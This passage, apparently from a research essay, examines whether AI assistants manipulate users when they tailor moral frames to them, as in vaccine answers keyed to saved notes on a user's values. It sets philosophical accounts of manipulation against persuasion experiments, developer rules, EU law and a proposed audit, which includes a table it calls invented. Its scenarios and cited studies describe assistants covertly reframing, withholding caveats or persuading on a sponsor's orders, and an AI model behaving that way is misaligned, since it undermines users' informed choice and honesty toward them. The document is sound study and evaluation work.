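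The reply is that people have always reached the same conclusion from different values. One person may oppose torture because of a religious belief and another because of the suffering it causes, and both can support the same law against it. Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would each find their own grounds for supporting democracy. He thought this would make their support stronger, because people hold more firmly to principles rooted in their deepest beliefs.

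Rawls also held that the duty to give public reasons applies mainly to judges, officials and candidates when they discuss fundamental political questions. It does not apply to the media or to what he called the background culture, which is civil society, including churches, universities and other associations. A parent's conversation with an assistant about measles seems to belong to the background culture, so Rawls's theory gives no reason to forbid a private moral argument in it.

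An assistant is still an unusual participant in that culture. A priest may argue from Catholic premises that few outsiders accept, but the whole congregation hears the same sermon and can discuss it afterwards. An assistant could speak as a Catholic to one person and as a secular humanist to the next, and neither would belong to a group that had heard the same argument and could discuss it.

Rawls's view of religious arguments in politics suggests a compromise. He allowed people to introduce them at any time, provided that they eventually also gave reasons that others could share. He thought the civil rights movement met this condition because its religious arguments supported constitutional values that other citizens held too. He also saw a benefit in citizens explaining their deeper reasons to one another. When people disagree about public money for church schools, for instance, this can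 reassure each side that the other is committed to democracy.

An assistant could give every user the same core answer, with the same figures, risks and sources, and keep any moral reason separate from it. In an answer about vaccination, for example, it could also mention that other people vaccinate for other reasons, such as to keep their child from getting sick or to protect a neighbor's baby. Users would then have the same facts to check and some idea of how people unlike them think.

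This is fairly easy for measles, because the shared answer rests on evidence. It is harder for a question like whether to support universal healthcare. The binding and individualizing arguments that Jansson and Strimling used had no factual claim in common, so an assistant would have no ready-made core answer to put first. It would have to set out both arguments and the main objections to the policy, and a user who wanted one good reason would get a much longer reply.

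## Is tailoring the moral frame to each user manipulation?

An assistant can manipulate someone even if every sentence it writes is honest. Suppose it tells a parent, "If loyalty matters to you, vaccination also protects your neighbors." This is true and makes no claim about the assistant's own values. But the parent may not know that the assistant mentioned loyalty because, based on a saved note about them, it expected that to persuade them.

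Manipulation usually means wrongful influence on belief or choice. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and some define manipulation in a way that leaves open whether it is wrong. On all the main accounts, an assistant can sometimes tailor a moral frame without manipulating anyone. The accounts differ most on cases where an assistant chooses a frame to change someone's mind and doesn't say so.

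### One answer, four reasons for the frame

Suppose four parents ask how well the measles vaccine works and all get the same accurate answer. It gives the 97% figure, mentions that about 3 in 100 vaccinated people can still catch measles, and adds that vaccination helps protect neighbors who can't have the vaccine. The only difference is why the assistant framed the answer in terms of loyalty:

- **Requested.** The parent asked what the vaccine means for their community.
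- **To explain.** The parent doesn't see why one family's choice matters to anyone else. A saved note mentions that they coach a youth team and often talk about loyalty, so the assistant expects this frame to make the point clear. It doesn't mention the note.
- **To persuade.** The parent has said they won't vaccinate. The assistant silently picks loyalty because it predicts that loyalty is the most likely to change their mind.
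- **For a sponsor.** A vaccine manufacturer runs the assistant and has told it to use whichever moral frame sells the most doses. The parent doesn't know this.

### Getting around a person's reasoning

Guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative, even though their targets still think about what to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, this makes it too narrow to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, though that view is common.

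Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives an example close to moral reframing. A presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. Gorin thinks the candidate plausibly manipulates them, even though his plan depends on them reasoning that he is like them and therefore worth voting for.

That inference is false, and this is a large part of why the candidate's behavior seems wrong. But the parents can see that vaccination protects their neighbors without inferring anything about the assistant.

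A weaker version of the view is that manipulation subverts reasoning without bypassing it. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor doesn't want to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, and she turns the treatment down. She wanted to live as long as possible, so the wording led her away from her goal. But Gorin adds that a doctor could use the same effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her considered judgment.

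The measles answer gives every parent the figures and a relevant reason, so it neither bypasses nor subverts their reasoning. Gorin would say this doesn't rule out manipulation, because he thinks people can manipulate others with good reasons. He imagines a candidate who cares only about global warming but adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them well. He thinks she manipulates the voters even if those policies are right, because she would have argued for anything that got her elected.

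El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, apply the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation to AI. They call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. They think appeals to emotion can be rational, since emotions often carry relevant information.

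These definitions mainly concern the output and its likely effects, so an identical answer should be judged in much the same way whatever the assistant's reason for choosing it. That is convenient for a developer who can read the answers but not the model's motives. But the definitions could fail to cover what is wrong with the manufacturer's instruction.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach might cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. An answer about measles could combine sound evidence with a hint that hesitant parents are bad neighbors.

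### Faulty emotions and misplaced attention

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention also falls short when a person dwells on something that matters less to the choice.

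The standard for attention is the most useful one for judging a moral frame, because a frame directs attention even when every fact is correct. Protecting neighbors is relevant to a decision about vaccination, but an answer with four sentences about neighbors and half a sentence about the parent's own child could distort that decision. The purity answer, which uses the phrase "disgusting disease", could cause more disgust than the risk of measles justifies.

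Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks well-meaning manipulators, who want people to do what they have good reason to do. Noggle's definition can handle some of these cases. If an assistant makes a parent feel excessive guilt so that they will protect their child, the guilt is still a faulty emotion, even though the choice is good.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. Some say manipulators must try to cause what they themselves regard as a fault, while others judge the fault by an objective standard. The political theorist Keith Dowding holds that speakers trying to persuade others in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This condition could rule out almost every moral frame an assistant might use, including one the user asked for. That seems too strict, because a parent who asks how vaccination relates to loyalty wants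 an answer about loyalty, not about the assistant's convictions.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying.

A parent can easily see that an answer mentions neighbors, but will find it much harder to tell that the assistant chose that reason because of a saved note, or that it would have given someone else a different one. How hidden this is depends partly on the product. Users can easily find out if the assistant lets them read its notes and truthfully answers questions like "why did you bring up my neighbors?"

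To be manipulation, the influence must also exploit a weakness. Susser and colleagues take a broad view of vulnerability that includes a person's particular hopes, fears and desires. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* also lists framing among the ways to exploit people's biases. But valuing loyalty is not a weakness in itself, since people rely partly on their values to make good decisions, though trusting whoever sounds like their own side is closer to one.

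Whether a loyalty frame exploits a weakness therefore depends on how it persuades. It may show the parent a reason they care about, or it may simply sound like a message from their group. The experiments on moral reframing have not settled which of these explains its effects.

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* argues that tailoring messages about the same product or candidate to different people goes beyond persuasion and approaches manipulation, especially when the messages target vulnerabilities such as a person's anxieties. An assistant that gives different parents different reasons to get the same vaccine does something similar, although explaining a fact to someone who asked is different from advertising.

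Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who wants to stop his daughter from visiting New York tells her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the target noticed it. Whether an act counted as manipulation would then depend on how alert the target was rather than on what the manipulator did. He worries that policymakers who believe manipulation must be hidden would find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies.

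### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals reasons for it. They may happen to offer a good reason, but they would have used something else if it had worked better.

AI systems may not have intentions, so Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, puts the view in terms of a system's function. The test is whether the aim of revealing reasons explains why the system uses a particular method. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which he says chooses videos for their effect on viewing rather than for any reason the viewer might have to watch them.

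Klenk's account fits assistants well. Suppose a developer rewards a model in training whenever users change their minds, and the model learns to appeal to loyalty. On this account, the appeal would be manipulative even if nobody planned it, because training reinforced it for its effect on users.

The account may also classify too much generative AI as manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that critics could worry about this, and that philosophers still need to work out what it takes to reveal a reason. A model trained on users' approval might choose even a plain answer because users like plain answers. But Klenk doesn't think all manipulation is wrong. He suspects, for example, that it is often permissible when parents influence young children.

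### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts give roughly these verdicts on whether the assistant manipulates each parent:

| Account | Requested | To explain | To persuade | For a sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No | No | No | No |
| Rational persuasion or manipulation (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | No | Only if the answer exploits a bias | Only if the answer exploits a bias |
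| Faulty beliefs, emotions or attention (Noggle) | No | No | Only if the emphasis is out of proportion | Yes, if the company encourages the parent to think the assistant is neutral |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, because it exploits no weakness | Yes, if it exploits group feeling | Yes, if it exploits group feeling |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

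They agree about the requested frame, though a request covers less than it may seem to. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly sign up to be persuaded, for example by weight-management services. But a parent who asks about the community has not agreed to an answer that omits side effects, or to hearing about the community in every later answer.

They also agree that choosing a frame to explain something is acceptable, at least when the answer is accurate and balanced. The accounts that focus on how the answer affects reasoning could also accept the persuasive and sponsored frames, since the text is the same. Klenk's account rules out both because of how the assistant chose them. If the assistant had chosen loyalty because it judged loyalty a good and relevant reason the parent had overlooked, the answer would be ordinary persuasion, even though the assistant hoped to change the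 parent's mind.

Two of the accounts differ on disclosed influence. If the manufacturer's assistant told users who ran it and why it was mentioning loyalty, the influence would no longer be hidden, so Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. Klenk still could, because the company would still be choosing whichever appeal sold the most doses.

Klenk's account seems the best guide to the sponsored frame. The manufacturer's instruction is troubling even when it produces a good answer, because the next parent will get a worse one if that sells more. Noggle's questions about proportion are easier to apply to a single answer, though, because a reader can check the emphasis without knowing how the assistant chose it.

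Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that manipulation is usually wrong to some degree, but that a good enough purpose can outweigh this. Preventing measles is a good purpose, but on this view it is better to do it without manipulation where possible, and an assistant usually can. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, models persuaded people better with facts than when told to use moral reframing, so the excuse that nothing else works is weak.

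### The case for tailoring

Defenders of tailoring can reply that every answer has a frame. A doctor describing an operation must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Even a plain answer that cites the CDC appeals to authority. If the assistant can't avoid influencing the parent, it might as well choose the frame that helps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this question with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones.

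The story is a good objection to the persuasive and sponsored frames, but a weaker one to the frame chosen to explain. A passenger who notices someone's injured arm and leans away from it also uses what they know about that person, and does nothing wrong. Every answer has a frame, but that doesn't settle which purposes for choosing one are acceptable.

Good teachers start from what their students care about. A teacher might use baseball to explain probability to a fan, and nobody would expect her to tell him that she chose the example for him. It seems odd, then, to call it manipulation when an assistant uses loyalty to explain why vaccination rates matter to someone who values loyalty.

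But the baseball example helps the student understand probability without telling him what to do, whereas "good neighbors look out for each other" gives the parent a moral reason to vaccinate. A good teacher also wants students to be able to disagree with her. An assistant that uses loyalty to explain how measles spreads is like that teacher if it then helps the parent consider the arguments against vaccinating, and more like a salesperson if it stops as soon as the parent agrees.

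The defenders' best argument is that a generic answer is unfair because it is already tailored to people who share its moral frame. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports that audits consistently find that the values in commercial models' answers are closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. People elsewhere may have to work harder to see why an answer matters to them. Similarly, a vaccine answer that relies on official authority is more useful to parents who trust officials than to parents who don't.

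Critics can accept all of this and still object to secret tailoring. An assistant could offer several reasons and let the parent decide which ones matter, or ask which would be useful. Both would help people whom the default serves badly, without guessing their values. A wrong guess would also be unfair, because it would give a person an answer meant for a stereotype. The argument therefore supports giving people a choice of frames more than it supports silently choosing for them.

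Defenders can also point out that tailoring has small effects. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the difference between two ads is usually much larger than the difference between personalized and generic versions of the same ad. Simon (2026) adds in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

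Small effects make tailoring less dangerous, but it could still be manipulation, since a manipulative appeal can fail. Simon's point about attention is also less reassuring when a parent has opened the assistant and asked it a question.

### Does telling people help?

If secrecy is what makes tailoring manipulative, telling people about it should solve the problem. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested such warnings with political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. They recruited people who scored especially high or low on openness to experience and used a language model to find ads likely to suit them.

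Each person rated five ads that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Five of the matching ads came with a pop-up that people had to close. In the final version, the pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

In three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people, the matching ads seemed more persuasive than the others, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Each experiment had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in persuasiveness, so a larger effect is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Disclosure also made no detectable difference in the phone-ad experiment by Matz and colleagues.

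The experiments measured how persuasive people found the ads, not whether the ads changed their minds. They also tailored the ads to personality instead of moral values. Some people may have considered the warning and decided they liked the ad anyway, which is a reasonable response to a style that suits them.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after researchers had warned them about the bias. If warnings often fail like this, a company could meet the demand for openness without giving users much protection.

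A small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, tested influence that people could hardly detect. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received data on changes in the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer how the person felt and adjust its tone without mentioning the data. The researchers told participants about the sensing halfway through.

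| | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before participants knew, out of 7 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations in which opinions moved towards the chatbot, before and after disclosure | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |

After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was no longer statistically significant, but there was no clear evidence that its effect on their opinions had changed. This suggests that people may become less impressed by a persuader without becoming harder to persuade.

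That interpretation is uncertain because the conversations after disclosure always came last, so participants may have grown tired of arguing. With only 24 people, the experiment could also have missed a large drop in the effect on opinions. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the data, so a more assertive style may explain some of its success.

Physiological data also differs from a stated value because a parent can read the note "cares about loyalty" and correct it, but can't check what a model inferred from their pupils. Even after participants learned about the sensing, they couldn't tell which replies it had affected. The same problem would arise if an assistant announced once, in its settings, that it "may personalize" answers. To judge the answer about neighbors, a parent would need to know that this particular reason came from a note about them.

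### Are a user's values fixed?

In the argument so far, the assistant discovers a user's values and works with them. But if talking to an assistant changes those values, the assistant may be appealing to preferences it helped create. Three studies from 2026 suggest this is possible.

Teng and colleagues asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgments and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the action above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

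| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row covers only the participants who rated some actions below 5, so it comes from a smaller group than the other two rows.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The neutral conversations covered both high and low ratings, so the stable average rating in them doesn't rule this out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did.

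They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it just as much. Changing one's mind about a particular manager is also less of a change than ceasing to care about fairness.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general change. They built one version of GPT-4o that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two, then gave their own judgments.

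Participants moved towards the kind of reasoning their model used, and the change was still present two weeks later, although it had weakened somewhat for rule-based reasoning. They judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. But in a second experiment, the changes carried over to people's views on social and political policies, which memory of the dilemmas alone would not explain.

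Both studies used models designed to push people in a particular direction, while Rahman and colleagues tested more ordinary assistants. In a preregistered experiment, 200 Americans gave written advice on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner was happy where they lived. Before writing, 150 of them discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma.

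The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, relative to the fixed text. Most of the change came from values related to success and status. All three models had a similar effect, but it had almost disappeared after the next task, which people did without AI. People's opinions of the model did not predict how much their priorities shifted.

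A temporary change in a user's priorities may do little harm in itself, but it could matter if the assistant saves it. Suppose a user discusses a job offer and comes away more focused on their career, and the assistant notes that "success matters most to this user". If it then frames later answers in terms of success, it appeals to a priority that its own conversation with the user may have produced. Asking users what they value is usually better than guessing, but their answer could reflect a passing mood if the question comes right after such a conversation.

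None of these studies tested whether moral reframing strengthens the values it appeals to. Covert arguments barely changed people's political views in the eight-week field experiment, which is a reason not to assume that small influences always add up. But El-Sayed and colleagues warn that over long interactions, AI can persuade people in steps too small to notice.

People's values also change when they talk to friends, read novels or have children, and few people would call all of these changes manipulation. A user might hear more about loyalty, think about it and decide it deserves more weight. But if an assistant has made loyalty more prominent without the user noticing, a later request to "explain it in terms of loyalty" is weaker evidence that the user freely chose the frame.

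## What do developers' rules and the law allow, and how could compliance be tested?

Developers, unlike philosophers, have to decide whether an assistant manipulates a hesitant parent by choosing a frame without saying so, because they must train their models either to do this or to avoid it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and their rules on manipulation, honesty, sycophancy and political balance all bear on moral reframing. European Union law also sets some limits.

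### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new edition has five core values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

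Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Users and developers can't change the highest rules. They can change "user-level" defaults, but only by explicitly asking. The model can relax the lowest rules, called guidelines, based on context or information about the user.

These levels partly answer the question about framing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes tone and style as guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults that shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A saved note about loyalty can therefore change how an answer sounds, but not its facts or balance. In ChatGPT, personalization must never override any rule above the guideline level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one and found these commitments unchanged.

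But a moral frame is partly style and partly content. "Good neighbors look out for each other" sets a tone, and it also gives a reason that brings its own facts. The October 2025 edition has more detailed rules about content. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models that:

- the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question;
- the assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis;
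- deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a form of lying.

The 2025 edition was strictest about politics. Users could ask for a persuasive speech for a broad audience, but not for a message designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his view. The assistant should decline to tailor its persuasion to him, but it can offer general arguments for the other candidate and information on subjects he cares about. OpenAI's reason is that if the assistant complied, anyone could get a targeted message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

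The approved reply still mentions that he might be interested in certain issues "as a parent with young daughters". So the assistant could use his circumstances to choose which subjects to cover, but not to choose the most effective argument. It is hard to tell from a finished answer which of these the assistant did.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps the general approach. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model shouldn't shape its answers to please the user, and that it should be objective by default but may argue for one side on request. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely.

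The most relevant addition is several pages on using memories and past conversations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing or letting it override the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This approach makes sense for a saved shoe size, but with moral values it encourages the undisclosed tailoring that Rawls's conditions for honest conjecture would rule out.

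Another new passage, however, warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. A model silently choosing which moral reason to give a user would have been a good hard case to include.

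### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic wrote its constitution, published in January 2026, mainly for Claude to read. It relies less on ranked rules than the Model Spec does and more on describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have.

It sets a high standard of honesty for Claude. Claude should basically never deceive anyone, including by deliberately creating false impressions with true statements or selective framing. It may choose what to emphasize and put things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. It should not flatter people or be sycophantic.

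Anthropic asks Claude not to manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the publicity test, except that Claude applies it to itself.

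Anthropic compares Claude's role on political topics to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if some people won't like the answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

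### The measles answers under both sets of rules

Both documents leave room for interpretation, and the OpenAI column below relies on the more detailed 2025 rules. The verdicts are therefore approximate.

| What the assistant does | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the vaccine in terms of loyalty because the parent asked | Permits it | Permits it |
| Uses a saved note to choose a loyalty explanation, with the same facts | Permits a change of tone; leaves a new moral reason open | Permits it if the reason is relevant and Claude would be comfortable disclosing the choice |
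| Silently chooses loyalty to change the mind of a parent who has refused | Forbids it by default | Leaves it open |
| Omits the 3 in 100 figure because the parent is enthusiastic | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Follows a vaccine maker's instruction to use whichever frame sells most | Leaves much of it open | Forbids manipulating the parent against their interests; leaves milder cases open |

Two of OpenAI's 2025 rules imply that, by default, the assistant shouldn't try to persuade the hesitant parent. It must not pursue its own agenda, and when a question has no valid opposing view, it should give a clear answer without trying to persuade the user. It could tell the parent that the vaccine works and correct a mistake about side effects, but it shouldn't look for the appeal most likely to succeed. If the parent says "convince me", the assistant could try, because OpenAI allows most persuasion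 on request.

Anthropic's text requires more judgment. Loyalty is relevant to a decision about a contagious disease, so Claude could mention the neighbors even while hoping the parent will reconsider. But if Claude chose that reason for its predicted effect and would rather not admit it, Claude would fail the disclosure test.

The purity answer does worse than the others under both documents. OpenAI's 2025 edition calls for an objective tone and few subjective terms on sensitive subjects, and "disgusting disease" hardly meets that standard. Anthropic's rules would allow "disgusting" only if it were an accurate and relevant appeal to emotion. "Keeping it out" is also hard to defend under either document because it misrepresents how the vaccine works.

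The largest gap in the Model Spec concerns instructions like the vaccine maker's. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override the default of objectivity, and the 2025 edition has an example in which a developer tells the assistant to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such an instruction. OpenAI applies its limit on personalization as a rule only in its own consumer products and encourages, but does not require, other developers to follow it. A separate usage policy forbids some kinds of deception, but a true statement about neighbors, chosen to sell doses, might not count.

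Anthropic also lets businesses adjust and restrict what Claude does, but not direct it to manipulate users against their own interests. This rule would stop the manufacturer's assistant from frightening parents into buying unnecessary doses. The rule is less clear when the sale also benefits the parent.

Under Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app, Gemini should likewise present several viewpoints on disputed political, religious or moral questions unless the user asks for a particular one. Google also doesn't want Gemini to make assumptions about a user's intent or judge their point of view. Read strictly, that rule would discourage Gemini from guessing that a parent who mentions church values purity.

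### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. A system breaks this rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
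3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act but left this ban unchanged.

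The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, and the EU's courts have the final say on what the law means. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, respects people's autonomy, and can appeal to emotion as well as reason. But they warn about systems that cause significant harm by tailoring highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. A company can violate the ban unintentionally, for instance if its model learned manipulative techniques in training.

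An ordinary answer about measles that appeals to loyalty almost certainly falls outside the ban, because a parent who has read the correct figures can still make an informed decision, and getting a healthy child vaccinated is not a significant harm. It is debatable whether a hidden moral frame is a "manipulative technique", for much the same reasons that philosophers disagree about whether it is manipulation.

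Suppose instead that an assistant notices a parent's fear of contamination and falsely tells them that the vaccine poisons a child's blood. The parent refuses the vaccine and the child catches measles. This case could meet every condition, and the assistant would have used the parent's values to mislead them.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, so it does not cover a person's concern for loyalty.

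The requirement of significant harm also means that the ban rarely covers small influences. If an assistant nudged millions of people towards one view of a public question, each person's decision might barely change, and it would be hard to show who had been harmed.

### The EU's limits on political targeting

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers messages from political actors or on their behalf, and other messages designed to influence elections, referendums or lawmaking. These messages are usually paid for or part of a campaign.

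Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not build profiles from sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and health.

An assistant that answers a question about measles is not engaging in political advertising, even if it uses a saved note. The same is true if a user asks for the arguments about compulsory vaccination and nobody is paying for the assistant to favor one side.

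If a campaign for compulsory vaccination paid to have an assistant promote its cause, however, the assistant could not lawfully use a profile of the parent's religion or politics to choose between a purity message and a fairness message. A profile that recorded only "values loyalty" is a harder case. Valuing loyalty is not obviously a philosophical belief, but an assistant that inferred it from the parent's political remarks would have used sensitive data.

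Notes about a user can cause legal trouble even when the topic isn't political. Under the EU's general data protection law, a company needs a special justification, such as explicit consent, to process information that reveals someone's religion, politics or health. The note "goes to church" reveals religion, so a company that used it without such a justification to write an answer about measles could break the law, even if the answer was honest and unmanipulative.

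### Testing for changes across users

A developer who wants to show that its assistant follows these rules needs to test more than the accuracy of individual answers. Every answer about measles could be accurate even if the assistant tells the parent who values purity less about the vaccine's limits than it tells everyone else.

Published tests already provide much of the method for testing compliance. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible. OpenAI's earlier evaluation of political bias, from October 2025, uses questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then grades the answers for faults such as presenting only one side, dismissing the user's view, or amplifying it.

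Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help for opposite political sides, such as an argument for each party's health policy. A grading model checks whether Claude's two answers helped both sides equally well.

These political tests vary the request. To catch moral reframing, a developer would keep the request the same and vary the user:

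1. Choose a question and list the facts that every good answer needs, before looking at any answers. For measles, these might be the 97% figure, the 3 in 100 figure, and the fact that some people can't have the vaccine.
2. Write user profiles that differ only in their values, with a child of the same age and health in each. Include a profile with an irrelevant note, such as one about a houseplant. Another might contain only a label such as "conservative", to check whether the assistant presumes values from it.
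3. Ask the question in a new chat each time, with many repetitions for each profile.
4. Break every answer into factual assertions, caveats, recommendations and moral appeals. A second model can do most of this, but people should check a sample without knowing which profile produced which answer.
5. Check whether the assertions are true, then compare how often each item appears for each profile.
6. Ask the assistant why it gave the moral reason it did, and check its explanation against the profile.

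The repetitions matter because answers vary by chance. In the small audit of ChatGPT's memory, answers to the same user differed about as much as answers to users with opposing politics. If an important caveat appeared in 90% of answers for one profile and 80% for another, a developer would need about 200 answers per profile to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Here is an invented result for one assistant, with 200 answers per profile:

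| Share of answers that include | Houseplant | Care | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 97% figure | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The 3 in 100 figure | 91% | 93% | 90% | 68% |
| Some people can't have the vaccine | 85% | 84% | 97% | 83% |
| A false or misleading assertion | 1% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| A recommendation nobody asked for | 22% | 24% | 61% | 25% |
| An appeal to loyalty | 6% | 8% | 83% | 7% |

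The developer should decide what counts as failure before running the test. One reasonable rule is that the assistant fails if any essential fact appears over 10 percentage points less often than with the houseplant note, or if errors or unrequested recommendations become over 10 points more common. By this rule, the assistant fails for purity because it drops the 3 in 100 figure and makes more misleading assertions. It also fails for loyalty because it starts telling parents what to do.

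The appeals to loyalty show that the assistant changed the frame, which the developer may have decided to allow, so they don't count as a failure. Users who value loyalty also hear more often about people who can't have the vaccine, but this doesn't deprive other users of that information, which still appears in more than 80% of the answers they get.

With so many comparisons, one or two could look like failures by chance. The developer should repeat any failed comparison with newly generated answers before changing the model. Even one seriously false statement, such as a claim that vaccinated children can't catch measles, deserves attention whatever the averages are.

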